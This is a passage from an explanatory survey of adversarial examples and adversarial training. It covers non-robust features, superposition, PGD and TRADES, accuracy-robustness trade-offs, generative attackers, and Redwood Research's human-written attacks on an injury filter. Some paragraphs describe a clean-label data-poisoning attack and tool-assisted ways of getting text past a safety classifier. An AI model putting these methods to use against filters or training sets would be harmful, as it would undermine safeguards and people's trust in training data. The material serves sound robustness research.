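All of this evidence comes from networks that learn from labels. Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features remain useful under three training objectives that don't use labels: matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks with each objective on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, then used labels only to fit a linear classifier on the learned features. They scored each kind of feature by its accuracy relative to original images under the same objective,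 and took the lowest score across the three objectives and ordinary supervised training. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between models of different designs when both were trained on labels, but poorly between models trained with different objectives. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, not "real" features.

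That conclusion depends on defining a real feature more strictly, as one that helps under every objective. Each image in the non-robust set looks like the picture it was made from, which is unrelated to its label. A network that learns to fill in missing patches gains little from a pattern too faint to see, so it will mostly represent the visible picture. The low score shows that label-free training makes poor use of these faint patterns, but they can still predict labels.

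### Features that share neurons

Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns in the data, but not how a network represents them. Recent work looks for the cause there, in superposition: a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features must overlap. (Another recent account, by Salvatore and colleagues, concerns the size of the region that each class occupies in image space.) If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then the value a later layer obtains for feature j is

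aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The sum is interference, which is usually small because few features are active in any one image. But suppose 200 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.05. Together they add 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as if feature j were fully present.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they represented more features per dimension, but left open how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

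For ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, the evidence was only indirect. It came from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's activity into separate features. These worked better on robust models, which suggests that those models have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated about 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. However, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) objects that other properties of the networks could affect how well an autoencoder works, and that nobody has ruled them out.

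In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence from an artificial task. Each input value supports one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total support, so they could recompute the true answer after every attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction that the overlaps between features predict. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs varied independently, but 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

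Stevinson and colleagues also narrowed the last layer of image classifiers. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ordinary classifiers often have hundreds of dimensions for these ten classes and still have a robust accuracy near zero, so crowding in the last layer cannot be the whole cause. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

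The superposition account is consistent with the shifted-label experiment. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, so a new network can learn from them, but they did not test this. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's brittleness to how it appears in the data, whereas in Stevinson and colleagues' account the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it overlaps. More room in the network might eliminate brittleness caused by overlap, but not brittleness that comes from the data.

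*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tries to join the two accounts. Its artificial data has 30 strong features and 70 that are 30 times weaker, which stand for non-robust features. Adversarial training made a small network drop exactly those 70, leaving fewer features to share the available dimensions. But the set-up makes this result likely, because the attacker can change the input by several times the largest value that a weak feature can take.

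### What "wrong information" can mean

A classifier that learned to recognise cats from pictures of birds had informative training data, whatever the pictures looked like. For perturbations of this kind, "wrong information" can only mean information that people do not accept as a reason for the label. That is a weaker criticism than saying the information does not predict the label, though the stronger criticism does apply to Nakkiran's examples.

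People also judge whether a change is small. Ilyas and colleagues show this with two classes whose measurements are normally distributed. For example, two measurements might have averages of +1 and +0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical member of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the first measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering the second by 0.2 reduces it to −3 and changes the predicted class. An ℓ2 budget treats the two changes as equal, but relative to the natural spread of the data, the second is 20 times as large.

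People may be wrong to reject such evidence where they do not define the label, as in the biopsy example. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images, where the altered pictures would look unchanged to a specialist, and finds useful non-robust features there too. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) find faint directions in image data that improve ordinary accuracy but that a robust classifier cannot use, so a developer who demands robustness gives up some real evidence.

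The best reason to give up the information in invisible changes is that an attacker can control it. Nakkiran points out that the shifted-label result implies an attack on the training data. An attacker alters every cat picture slightly towards "deer", does the same for the other classes, and leaves all the labels correct. The network learns to associate the deer pattern with the label "cat", so it tends to call real deer cats. From the original figures, he infers that such a classifier would give the shifted answer 43.7% of the time. A person checking the training set would see nothing wrong with the pictures or the labels.

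## Training on the worst small change, step by step

Developers use adversarial training to make a classifier ignore patterns that an attacker can control. They attack the network throughout training and teach it to give the altered images their original labels.

### Half clean images, half altered ones

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and altered images, but their search was too slow for extensive experiments. The fast gradient sign method removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in a loss that gives equal weight to each image x and its altered version:

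½·L(x, y) + ½·L(x + ε·sign(∇L), y)

L(x, y) is the loss on image x when the correct label is y, and both halves use the same y. The researchers recomputed the altered images as the weights changed, so the network kept training on images that could fool its current version.

On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell, from 1.14% to about 0.78%. But when the network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

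Networks trained on random noise within the same budget still got 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples wrong. Random changes mostly cancel out in the score, as in the linear calculation earlier, so they rarely give the network a harder example to learn from.

A network trained only against single gradient steps, however, can fail against stronger attacks without its developers noticing.

### Minimising the worst loss

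Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the goal instead of the attack. They fixed the set of changes that a classifier should withstand, then looked for the weights that do best against the worst of them. If θ stands for all the network's weights, the objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

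In the part in brackets, the attacker finds the permitted change to one image that raises the loss most, with the weights fixed. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights that make this worst loss small on average. The attacker can also leave the image unaltered (δ = 0), so the worst loss is never below the clean loss, and the objective needs no separate term for clean images.

A small worst loss guarantees protection against every attack within the budget, known or unknown. If the worst loss for an image is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the correct label keeps more than half of the probability under any change within the budget, so the model still classifies the image correctly. But this guarantee requires the true maximum loss, so an attack that finds only a fairly bad change can't provide it.

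Deep networks have no exact formula for the maximum, as linear classifiers do, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

### One training step

The procedure for one batch of images has five steps:

1. Draw a batch from the training set, for example 128 images with their labels.
2. Add a random δ within the budget to each image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take about ten PGD steps, each of which moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and then clips it back into the budget.
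4. Compute the loss on the resulting images with the original labels, and move the weights in the direction that lowers it.
5. Discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

Each PGD step applies the rule

x′ ← clip(x′ + α·sign(∇L(x′))),

where α is the step size and ∇L(x′) is the gradient at the current altered image, not at the original. Recomputing the gradient lets the attack follow a loss surface that bends.

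With ε = 8 and α = 2, a colour value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can rise to at most 108. If the random start moves it to 103 and the slope stays positive, the next two steps raise it to 105 and 107. The third step would raise it to 109, so clipping reduces it to 108, where it stays unless the slope changes sign. A value that starts at 252 cannot go above 255, because the result must still be a valid image.

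*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that under the ℓ∞ rule, the attacker can enforce the budget and the pixel range in either order and get the same result. Under the ℓ2 rule, both orders give a valid image, but neither is guaranteed to give the nearest one.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2, enough to move a pixel value across most of the 16 levels between −8 and +8. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. They chose a new random start each time an image came up again, so the attack covered different parts of the allowed range.

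The attack takes most of the computation. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. Ten steps therefore require 11 pairs of passes per image instead of one. Over 100 rounds of training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the total rises from 5 million pairs to 55 million. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, likewise describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, though they mention later algorithms that remove most of the extra computation.

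### Why the attacker's reaction can be ignored

The weight update treats δ as a constant, but δ came from an attack on the current weights. After the update, a different change may be the worst one, so it is not obvious that a step computed for the old δ lowers the new worst loss.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, shows when it does. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single δ* gives the maximum, then

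gradient of the worst loss = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed.

The artificial loss θδ − δ²/2 has one weight, θ, and a one-number perturbation, δ. At θ = 2, the attacker's best choice is δ = 2, and the loss is 2. If θ rises to 2.01 while δ stays at 2, the loss becomes 2.02. If the attacker also moves δ to 2.01, the loss becomes 2.02005. Moving δ adds only 0.00005 because the loss was already near its maximum over δ, where small changes in δ have little effect.

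Real networks violate the theorem's conditions because their loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues regard these as harmless, since training almost never lands exactly on one. A more serious problem is that when several different changes tie for worst, the gradient at one of them may not show how to lower the worst loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues proved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). Mądry and colleagues had inferred that the gradient at any of the tied changes would work.

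Training on only the worst change can raise the worst loss. Suppose changes A and B to the same image tie for the highest loss, and the loss gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 2) under A and (1, −1) under B. A training step against A's gradient, with step size 0.01, lowers the loss under A by 0.05 but raises the loss under B by 0.01, so the worst loss rises. A smaller step would also raise it. With step size 0.01, a step against (1, 0), which is one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's, would lower both losses by 0.01.

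*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that Latorre and colleagues' remedy takes several adversarial examples for an image and searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients. Early in training on CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than the standard method, PGD training. But PGD training still performed better on networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each layer's outputs, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

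### When the attack misses the worst change

A poor attack can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with one weight θ, where the loss is (θx′)² when θx′ is positive and zero otherwise. The attacker may choose any x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst choice is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its slope in θ is 2, so training would reduce θ. But the loss is flat in x′ at x′ = 0, and if the attack stops there, the loss and its slope in θ are both zero, so training leaves θ unchanged.

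Mądry and colleagues therefore checked how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the budget, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse changes than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated, much worse changes could still exist. Even if the conjecture is true, a high loss may not be the right thing to look for.

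Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that a change can maximise the loss without causing an error. With ten classes, suppose one permitted change gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The loss is 2.2, but the answer is still right. Another permitted change gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks the first change, which causes no error.

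Their alternative gives the attacker a different objective from the developer. For each wrong class, the attacker maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the image with the largest difference. A positive difference means an error. The developer still minimises the usual loss on that image. On CIFAR-10 this takes nine attacks instead of one. The method reached about the same robustness as standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on test images that often sets in late in training. The similar robustness suggests the mismatch between loss and error is not the main limit on standard adversarial training, though it does affect how training behaves.

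### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues' method worked well despite these gaps in the theory. Their adversarially trained MNIST network classified 98.8% of digits correctly when they were clean and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starts with ε = 0.3. An ordinary network of the same design fell to 6.4% accuracy under a single gradient step.

CIFAR-10 was harder. A wide network with ordinary training scored 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under 20 PGD steps at 8/255. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy to 87.3% and raised its accuracy under attack to 45.8%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker had to build the images on an independently trained copy of the network. Madry and colleagues called the 45.8% white-box result significant but "still far from satisfactory", and later methods have improved on it.

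The researchers also looked inside the MNIST network to see how it resisted the attack. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. The layer rescaled the image and set every value below a threshold to zero, which erased small changes to dark pixels. When they built these features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so thresholds lose little information. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have many intermediate values, which may partly explain why that dataset proved harder.

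Network size also mattered. Very small networks trained against PGD learned to give the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task from clean images. A boundary that keeps a whole box of altered images on the right side can be much more complicated than one that only separates the originals, and these networks lacked the capacity for it.

### One human label for the whole budget

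A person contributes to this procedure only once, by labelling the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to active learning, in which an algorithm selects new inputs for a person to label, except that in adversarial training the labels are copied from nearby points.

Under that rule, one human label at 8/255 covers as many as 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, different images, because each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels. The label-preservation assumption justifies this. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* found no rigorous argument for the customary budget sizes and suggests that researchers chose them empirically.

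Because the attack searches for high loss, exceptions also have a disproportionate effect on training. Suppose that a few images within the budget look like another class to people. A good classifier gives them their new label, so its loss against the copied label is high. The attack will therefore tend to select those images, and training then penalises the classifier for labelling them correctly.

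### Separating accuracy from stability

The min-max objective combines two demands, that the answer be correct and that it not change within the budget. Zhang and colleagues separate them. They divide the error rate under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of clean images the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that a permitted change can move across a class boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a measured boundary error of 41.5%, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%.

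Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. If f(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, the loss is

L(f(x), y) + β·[ max over δ within the budget of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses this form, while Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ and allow other measures of difference.

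In the earlier linear example, the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 62% for the original picture and 38% after the attack. The accuracy term is about 0.48 and the divergence about 0.12. With β = 1, the divergence makes up a fifth of the total loss. With β = 6, it makes up about 60%, so training gives much more weight to keeping the answer constant.

Zhang and colleagues tested several values of β by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacking it with 20 PGD steps. At β = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy was 26.5%. These changed to 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and to 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. A larger network trained with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack.

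Unlike ordinary PGD, the attack inside TRADES is designed to change the network's answer rather than make it wrong. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so an attack starting there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore first shift the image by a very small random amount.

The stability term contains no label, so developers can compute it on unlabelled images. It assumes only that x and x + δ should get the same answer. But if the network calls an unaltered image of a cat a dog, the stability term rewards it for calling every altered version a dog as well, and only the accuracy term pushes it towards "cat".

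To show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, Zhang and colleagues describe points on a line whose correct label alternates between positive and negative in stretches of length ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while one that always predicts "positive" has 50% for both. But every point lies within ε of points in the other class. The perfect classifier's robust error is 100% only because the definition keeps the original label even when a change moves a point into the other class. The example therefore does not show that accuracy and robustness conflict when small changes preserve the correct label.

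### A task on which robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more informative model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of, say, 10,000 weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03·y and variance 1.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03·y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that answers with the sign of the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

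An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 shifts each weak feature against the label, which changes its mean from 0.03·y to −0.03·y. The average then has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time, so accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. A classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No way of combining the features avoids this conflict. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of those. On the rest, it must follow the weak features against the strong one. When the strong feature is correct, the attack reverses the weak features, so the input looks exactly like one of these cases and the classifier again follows the weak features, which are now wrong. Under attack, it can therefore be right on at most a fifth of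 the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is correct, or 19% of all inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in general, a classifier with a clean error of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and robust accuracy can equal clean accuracy only once clean accuracy falls to 95%. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

They also prove that the training objective determines which solution a simple linear classifier reaches. With weak features slightly stronger than these, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the worst-case loss gives 95% for both.

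Taking turns may not reach that minimum. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that training a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features may never settle if attacker and classifier alternately make their best reply to each other. With the numbers above, the attacker first reverses the weak features to −0.03·y. The classifier's best reply is to read the weak features backwards. The attacker then shifts them the other way, to 0.09·y, and the classifier has to return to its original rule. They also prove that a stable solution exists, at which neither side can gain by changing alone, and that it is robust. Practical training takes small steps instead of best replies, so it need not cycle this way, but the result shows that attacking and correcting in turn does not guarantee a robust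 classifier.

How far the model of Tsipras and colleagues applies to photographs depends on what determines the label. After the attack, a typical input's weak features favour the opposite class by a factor of about 66 million, while the strong feature favours the original class by a factor of 19. Someone who knew the distribution but not the attack would therefore put the odds of the opposite class at more than three million to one. This supports the objection in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under that paper's definition.

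The model fits the biopsy case well. Editing the image doesn't change the diagnosis, the visible signs are right 95% of the time, and the remaining accuracy comes from faint signs that an attacker can forge. The model fits the mug case less well. If people define the label by what they can see, the strong feature is always right, and a classifier that uses only that feature is both accurate and robust.

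*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) similarly argues that images of different classes in standard collections are far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust, so the trade-off there is "not intrinsic". Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility. They noted that even if such a classifier exists, current networks may owe part of their accuracy to non-robust features, and will lose that part when training makes them stop using those features. Consistent with this, they found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, much as it had for Goodfellow and colleagues, but reduced it with the full training sets.

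## Adversaries that generate new examples, and who labels them

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from scratch on each image and can only alter existing images. A generative adversary is a model that researchers train, or search through, to produce inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Some generative adversaries make a small change to a photograph, so its human label still applies. Others create a new image or text, which someone then has to label.

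### Two networks in competition

These methods grew out of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to produce realistic images. A GAN has two parts. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Both train on the same quantity, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

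min over G of max over D of [ average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z ]

If the discriminator gives a real image a probability of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, about −0.33. If the generator improves until its image gets 0.6, the sum falls to about −1.02. Once generated images are exactly as varied and realistic as real ones, the discriminator can do no better than give every image 0.5, which makes the sum about −1.39. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the developer knows which ones came from the generator.

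When researchers replace the discriminator with an image classifier, the generator succeeds whenever the classifier's answer differs from the intended class, even if the picture is unconvincing. It could output meaningless static. If the goal is a cat that the classifier calls "dog", the generator could also draw a dog, in which case the classifier would be right and the label "cat" would be wrong. To prevent both failures, a method needs another check, such as a limit on the size of the change, a discriminator, a second classifier or a human.

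### Generators that alter existing images

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, used a generator for adversarial training. Its input is the gradient of the classifier's probability for the correct label, and its output is a perturbation δ. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each slope, whereas this generator learns its own rule for turning slopes into changes. Its loss is

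p(y | x + δ) + c·‖δ‖²,

where p(y | x + δ) is the probability the classifier still gives to the correct label, ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes, and c sets the price of a large change.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. A perturbation with ‖δ‖² = 1 would lower this to 0.5, and one with ‖δ‖² = 4 would lower it to 0.1. With c = 0.1, the losses are 0.9 for no change, 0.6 for the smaller change and 0.5 for the larger one, so the generator learns to make the larger one. With c = 1, the losses are 0.9, 1.5 and 4.1, so the generator learns to change nothing. The method therefore has no fixed perturbation budget, and copying the original label is safe only if the developer has chosen c well.

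Training alternates between one update to the generator and one to the classifier. The classifier's loss weights the original and altered images equally, as in the first training with the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the generator's small perturbations lowered accuracy more than single gradient steps of the same size. A classifier trained against them also resisted attacks better than one trained with the fast gradient sign method. But Lee and colleagues attacked both classifiers with only a single gradient step, so the comparison does not show how well the classifiers would resist PGD.

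A strict limit on the size of the change is easy to add. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) passed the attacker network's output through a function that keeps every value between −1 and 1, then multiplied the result by the budget, ε. If ε is 8 pixel levels, a value of 0.75 becomes a change of 6 levels, and no change can exceed 8. Their simplest attacker received only the image, a second also received the gradient, and a third applied the same network twice to imitate a two-step gradient attack.

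PGD solves a separate problem for every image, while a single attacker network serves the whole training set and can learn patterns that many perturbations share. Jiang and colleagues reported that training with such a network gave better robust accuracy than PGD training, with less computation. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) gives another reason to use generators: gradient attacks with many steps tend to produce examples with little variety.

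Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, brought the discriminator back. The generator in their system, AdvGAN, takes an image and outputs a perturbation, and its loss has three parts:

L = L_fool + α·L_GAN + β·max(0, ‖δ‖ − d)

L_fool is low when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen wrong class. L_GAN is the GAN objective, with a discriminator that compares altered images with real ones. The last term is zero until the perturbation's ℓ2 length exceeds d, and then rises in proportion to the excess. The weights α and β set the importance of realism and perturbation size.

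The discriminator also made the attack more effective. On handwritten digits, with the same limit of 0.3 per pixel, AdvGAN fooled the classifier 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. After training, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than a hundredth of a second, while a method that optimises each image separately took more than three hours. That speed would be useful for adversarial training, although the generator has to keep learning as the classifier changes.

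To check realism, Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of photographs, one original and one altered by at most 0.01 per pixel value. The workers chose the altered photograph as the more realistic one 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers did not ask them what the photographs showed, but changes of under three pixel levels are very unlikely to affect the answer.

AdvGAN is less effective against defended models. Most tests assumed the attacker did not know about the defence, so the generator trained against an undefended network and its images were then tested on the defended one. Against CIFAR-10 networks trained on multi-step attacks, it succeeded 29% and 21% of the time. When the generator could train directly against Mądry and colleagues' published digit classifier, it reduced accuracy to 88.9%. Their own strongest PGD attack had already reduced it to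 89.3%, so the generator found few errors that PGD had missed.

### Images made from scratch

A real attacker might not start with someone else's photograph. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign. An attacker could put stickers on an existing sign, but could also make a new one with a different font or size that drivers still recognise and a classifier does not.

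An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x that people can classify and for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the human label and f(x) is the classifier's. Ordinary adversarial examples are a special case, because they must also lie within ε of a test image that the classifier gets right.

To find such images, Song and colleagues trained a generator g(z, y) that takes random numbers z and a class y and draws an image of that class. They then left the generator's weights alone and searched for a z that the attacked classifier would get wrong. The search minimises a sum of three terms:

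- The first is low when the attacked classifier gives the wrong class that the attacker wants.
- The second penalises moving z too far from a random starting point, because otherwise the search might keep finding the same image.
- The third is low when a separate classifier, trained along with the generator, still recognises the intended class.

The third term should keep the search from turning a 3 into an 8. It works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not prove.

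Five online workers then chose a label for each image or said that it fitted no class, and the majority answer counted as correct. On ordinary handwritten digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

The first targets were two certified digit classifiers, whose developers could prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 would not change the answer on most images. The search produced 1,000 images per digit against each classifier, and each classifier misclassified all of its images. Workers agreed with the intended label on 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% against the other. The proofs remain correct because they cover only small changes to existing images, not newly generated ones.

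Adversarially trained classifiers did no better. Workers confirmed the intended label on 85.2% of the images that fooled Mądry and colleagues' digit network, 84.2% of those that fooled a network for photographed house numbers, and 91.1% of those that fooled a network that classified faces as male or female. PGD attacks within the usual limits on perturbation size succeeded against the same three networks 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but a network that resists small changes can still be fooled by new images.

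Many of these failures were specific to the attacked network, however. Song and colleagues took the digits that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network, kept those with confirmed labels and gave them to five other classifiers. Those classifiers still labelled between 77% and 95% of them correctly. (Researchers have since used similar searches to compare how models and people draw the boundaries between classes.)

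### Where the label comes from

The remaining 9% to 16% of the images are a nuisance for an attacker but a more serious problem for a developer, because training on them with the generator's intended labels would teach the classifier some wrong answers. Agreement also varied widely around the average. When the generator was supposed to draw a 1, workers agreed that the result was a 1 only 48.3% of the time for one certified classifier and 57.3% for the other.

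Even a very accurate generator can have this problem, because the search selects examples where the classifier disagrees with the intended label. Suppose a generator draws 10,000 digits and gets 100 of them wrong, for example by drawing a 7 when asked for a 1. A classifier that misreads 1% of the correct drawings will disagree with the intended label on about 99 of them. It will also disagree on nearly all of the 100 bad drawings, because it correctly classifies what was drawn. About half of the apparent failures are then the generator's mistakes. If the classifier improves until it misreads only 0.1% of the correct drawings, there are about 10 real failures and still about 100 false ones, so a developer can trust the labels of the apparent failures even less than before.

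Human labels would solve this, but they are expensive. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, five million altered images inherited their labels from 50,000 originals. Having five workers label each of five million new images would take 25 million judgements. Song and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 because its labels are more ambiguous to workers than those of digits. Developers can reduce the cost by trusting a generator to draw the right class, as they do when they add ordinary images from diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, to their training data. But those images do not come from a search for the classifier's errors.

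In 2016, Taylor and colleagues considered using GANs to learn conservative concepts and raised a different objection. Telling examples apart can be much easier than making them. In their screwdriver example, if the system doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on real screwdrivers, the critic (the discriminator) can reject every screwdriver it makes, however good the tool is otherwise.

The GAN objective makes this worse. If the discriminator turns a score s into a probability p that an example is real, the slope of log(1 − p) with respect to s is −p. The generator gets a useful signal at p = 0.5, but the signal is 500 times weaker at p = 0.001, so a discriminator that detects nearly every fake provides almost no guidance. Other objectives, including the one Song and colleagues used, reduce this problem, but a better signal does not give the generator abilities it lacks.

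A weak critic causes the opposite failure. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to answer questions as a person would, while a second system, the critic, tries to tell its answers from human ones. If the critic can judge grammar but not content, the first system will learn only to write grammatical answers.

Song and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Workers who saw a generated digit next to a real one picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. PGD images were easier to detect, at 88% to 93%, when their budget was large enough to fool the same classifiers about as often as the generated digits did. If people can see the difference, a classifier may learn to detect it too. It could then do well on generated examples by recognising the generator's style, without becoming more reliable on natural ones.

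### Human adversaries and a filter for injuries

The label problem is harder in text, where no simple measure of a change's size guarantees that the meaning stays the same. Changing "nobody was hurt" to "somebody was hurt" alters only a few letters but reverses the meaning.

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, therefore relied on people to write and label the adversarial examples (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second, smaller model, the classifier, had to reject any proposal in which a person or animal suffered a new injury or an existing injury got worse. Redwood chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for failures that would be unacceptable even once, and hoped to make the classifier so reliable that no one could find a case where it failed.

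The training loop had four stages:

1. Contractors labelled passages from amateur fiction, each with a final sentence written by the language model. The first classifier trained on these.
2. Contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but received an injury score below 5%.
3. GPT-3, a larger language model, paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
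4. Contractors edited injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score.

People then labelled all of the new passages, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them.

| Source of training passages | Number | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with generated endings | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
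| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted edits | 4,904 | 62% |

The last column shows why the researchers could not simply copy the intended labels. Contractors submitted a handwritten passage only if they believed it described an injury, but the labellers agreed less than half the time. If the researchers had assumed every paraphrase kept its intended meaning, they would have mislabelled about four in five paraphrases. The selection effect is the same as with generated digits, because passages that do not really describe an injury are the easiest to get past a good classifier.

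### What adversarial training changed

In use, the filter accepted a sentence only if its injury score was below about 0.2%. It rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, and the language model generated new ones until one passed. This lowered the quality of the stories only slightly. People preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

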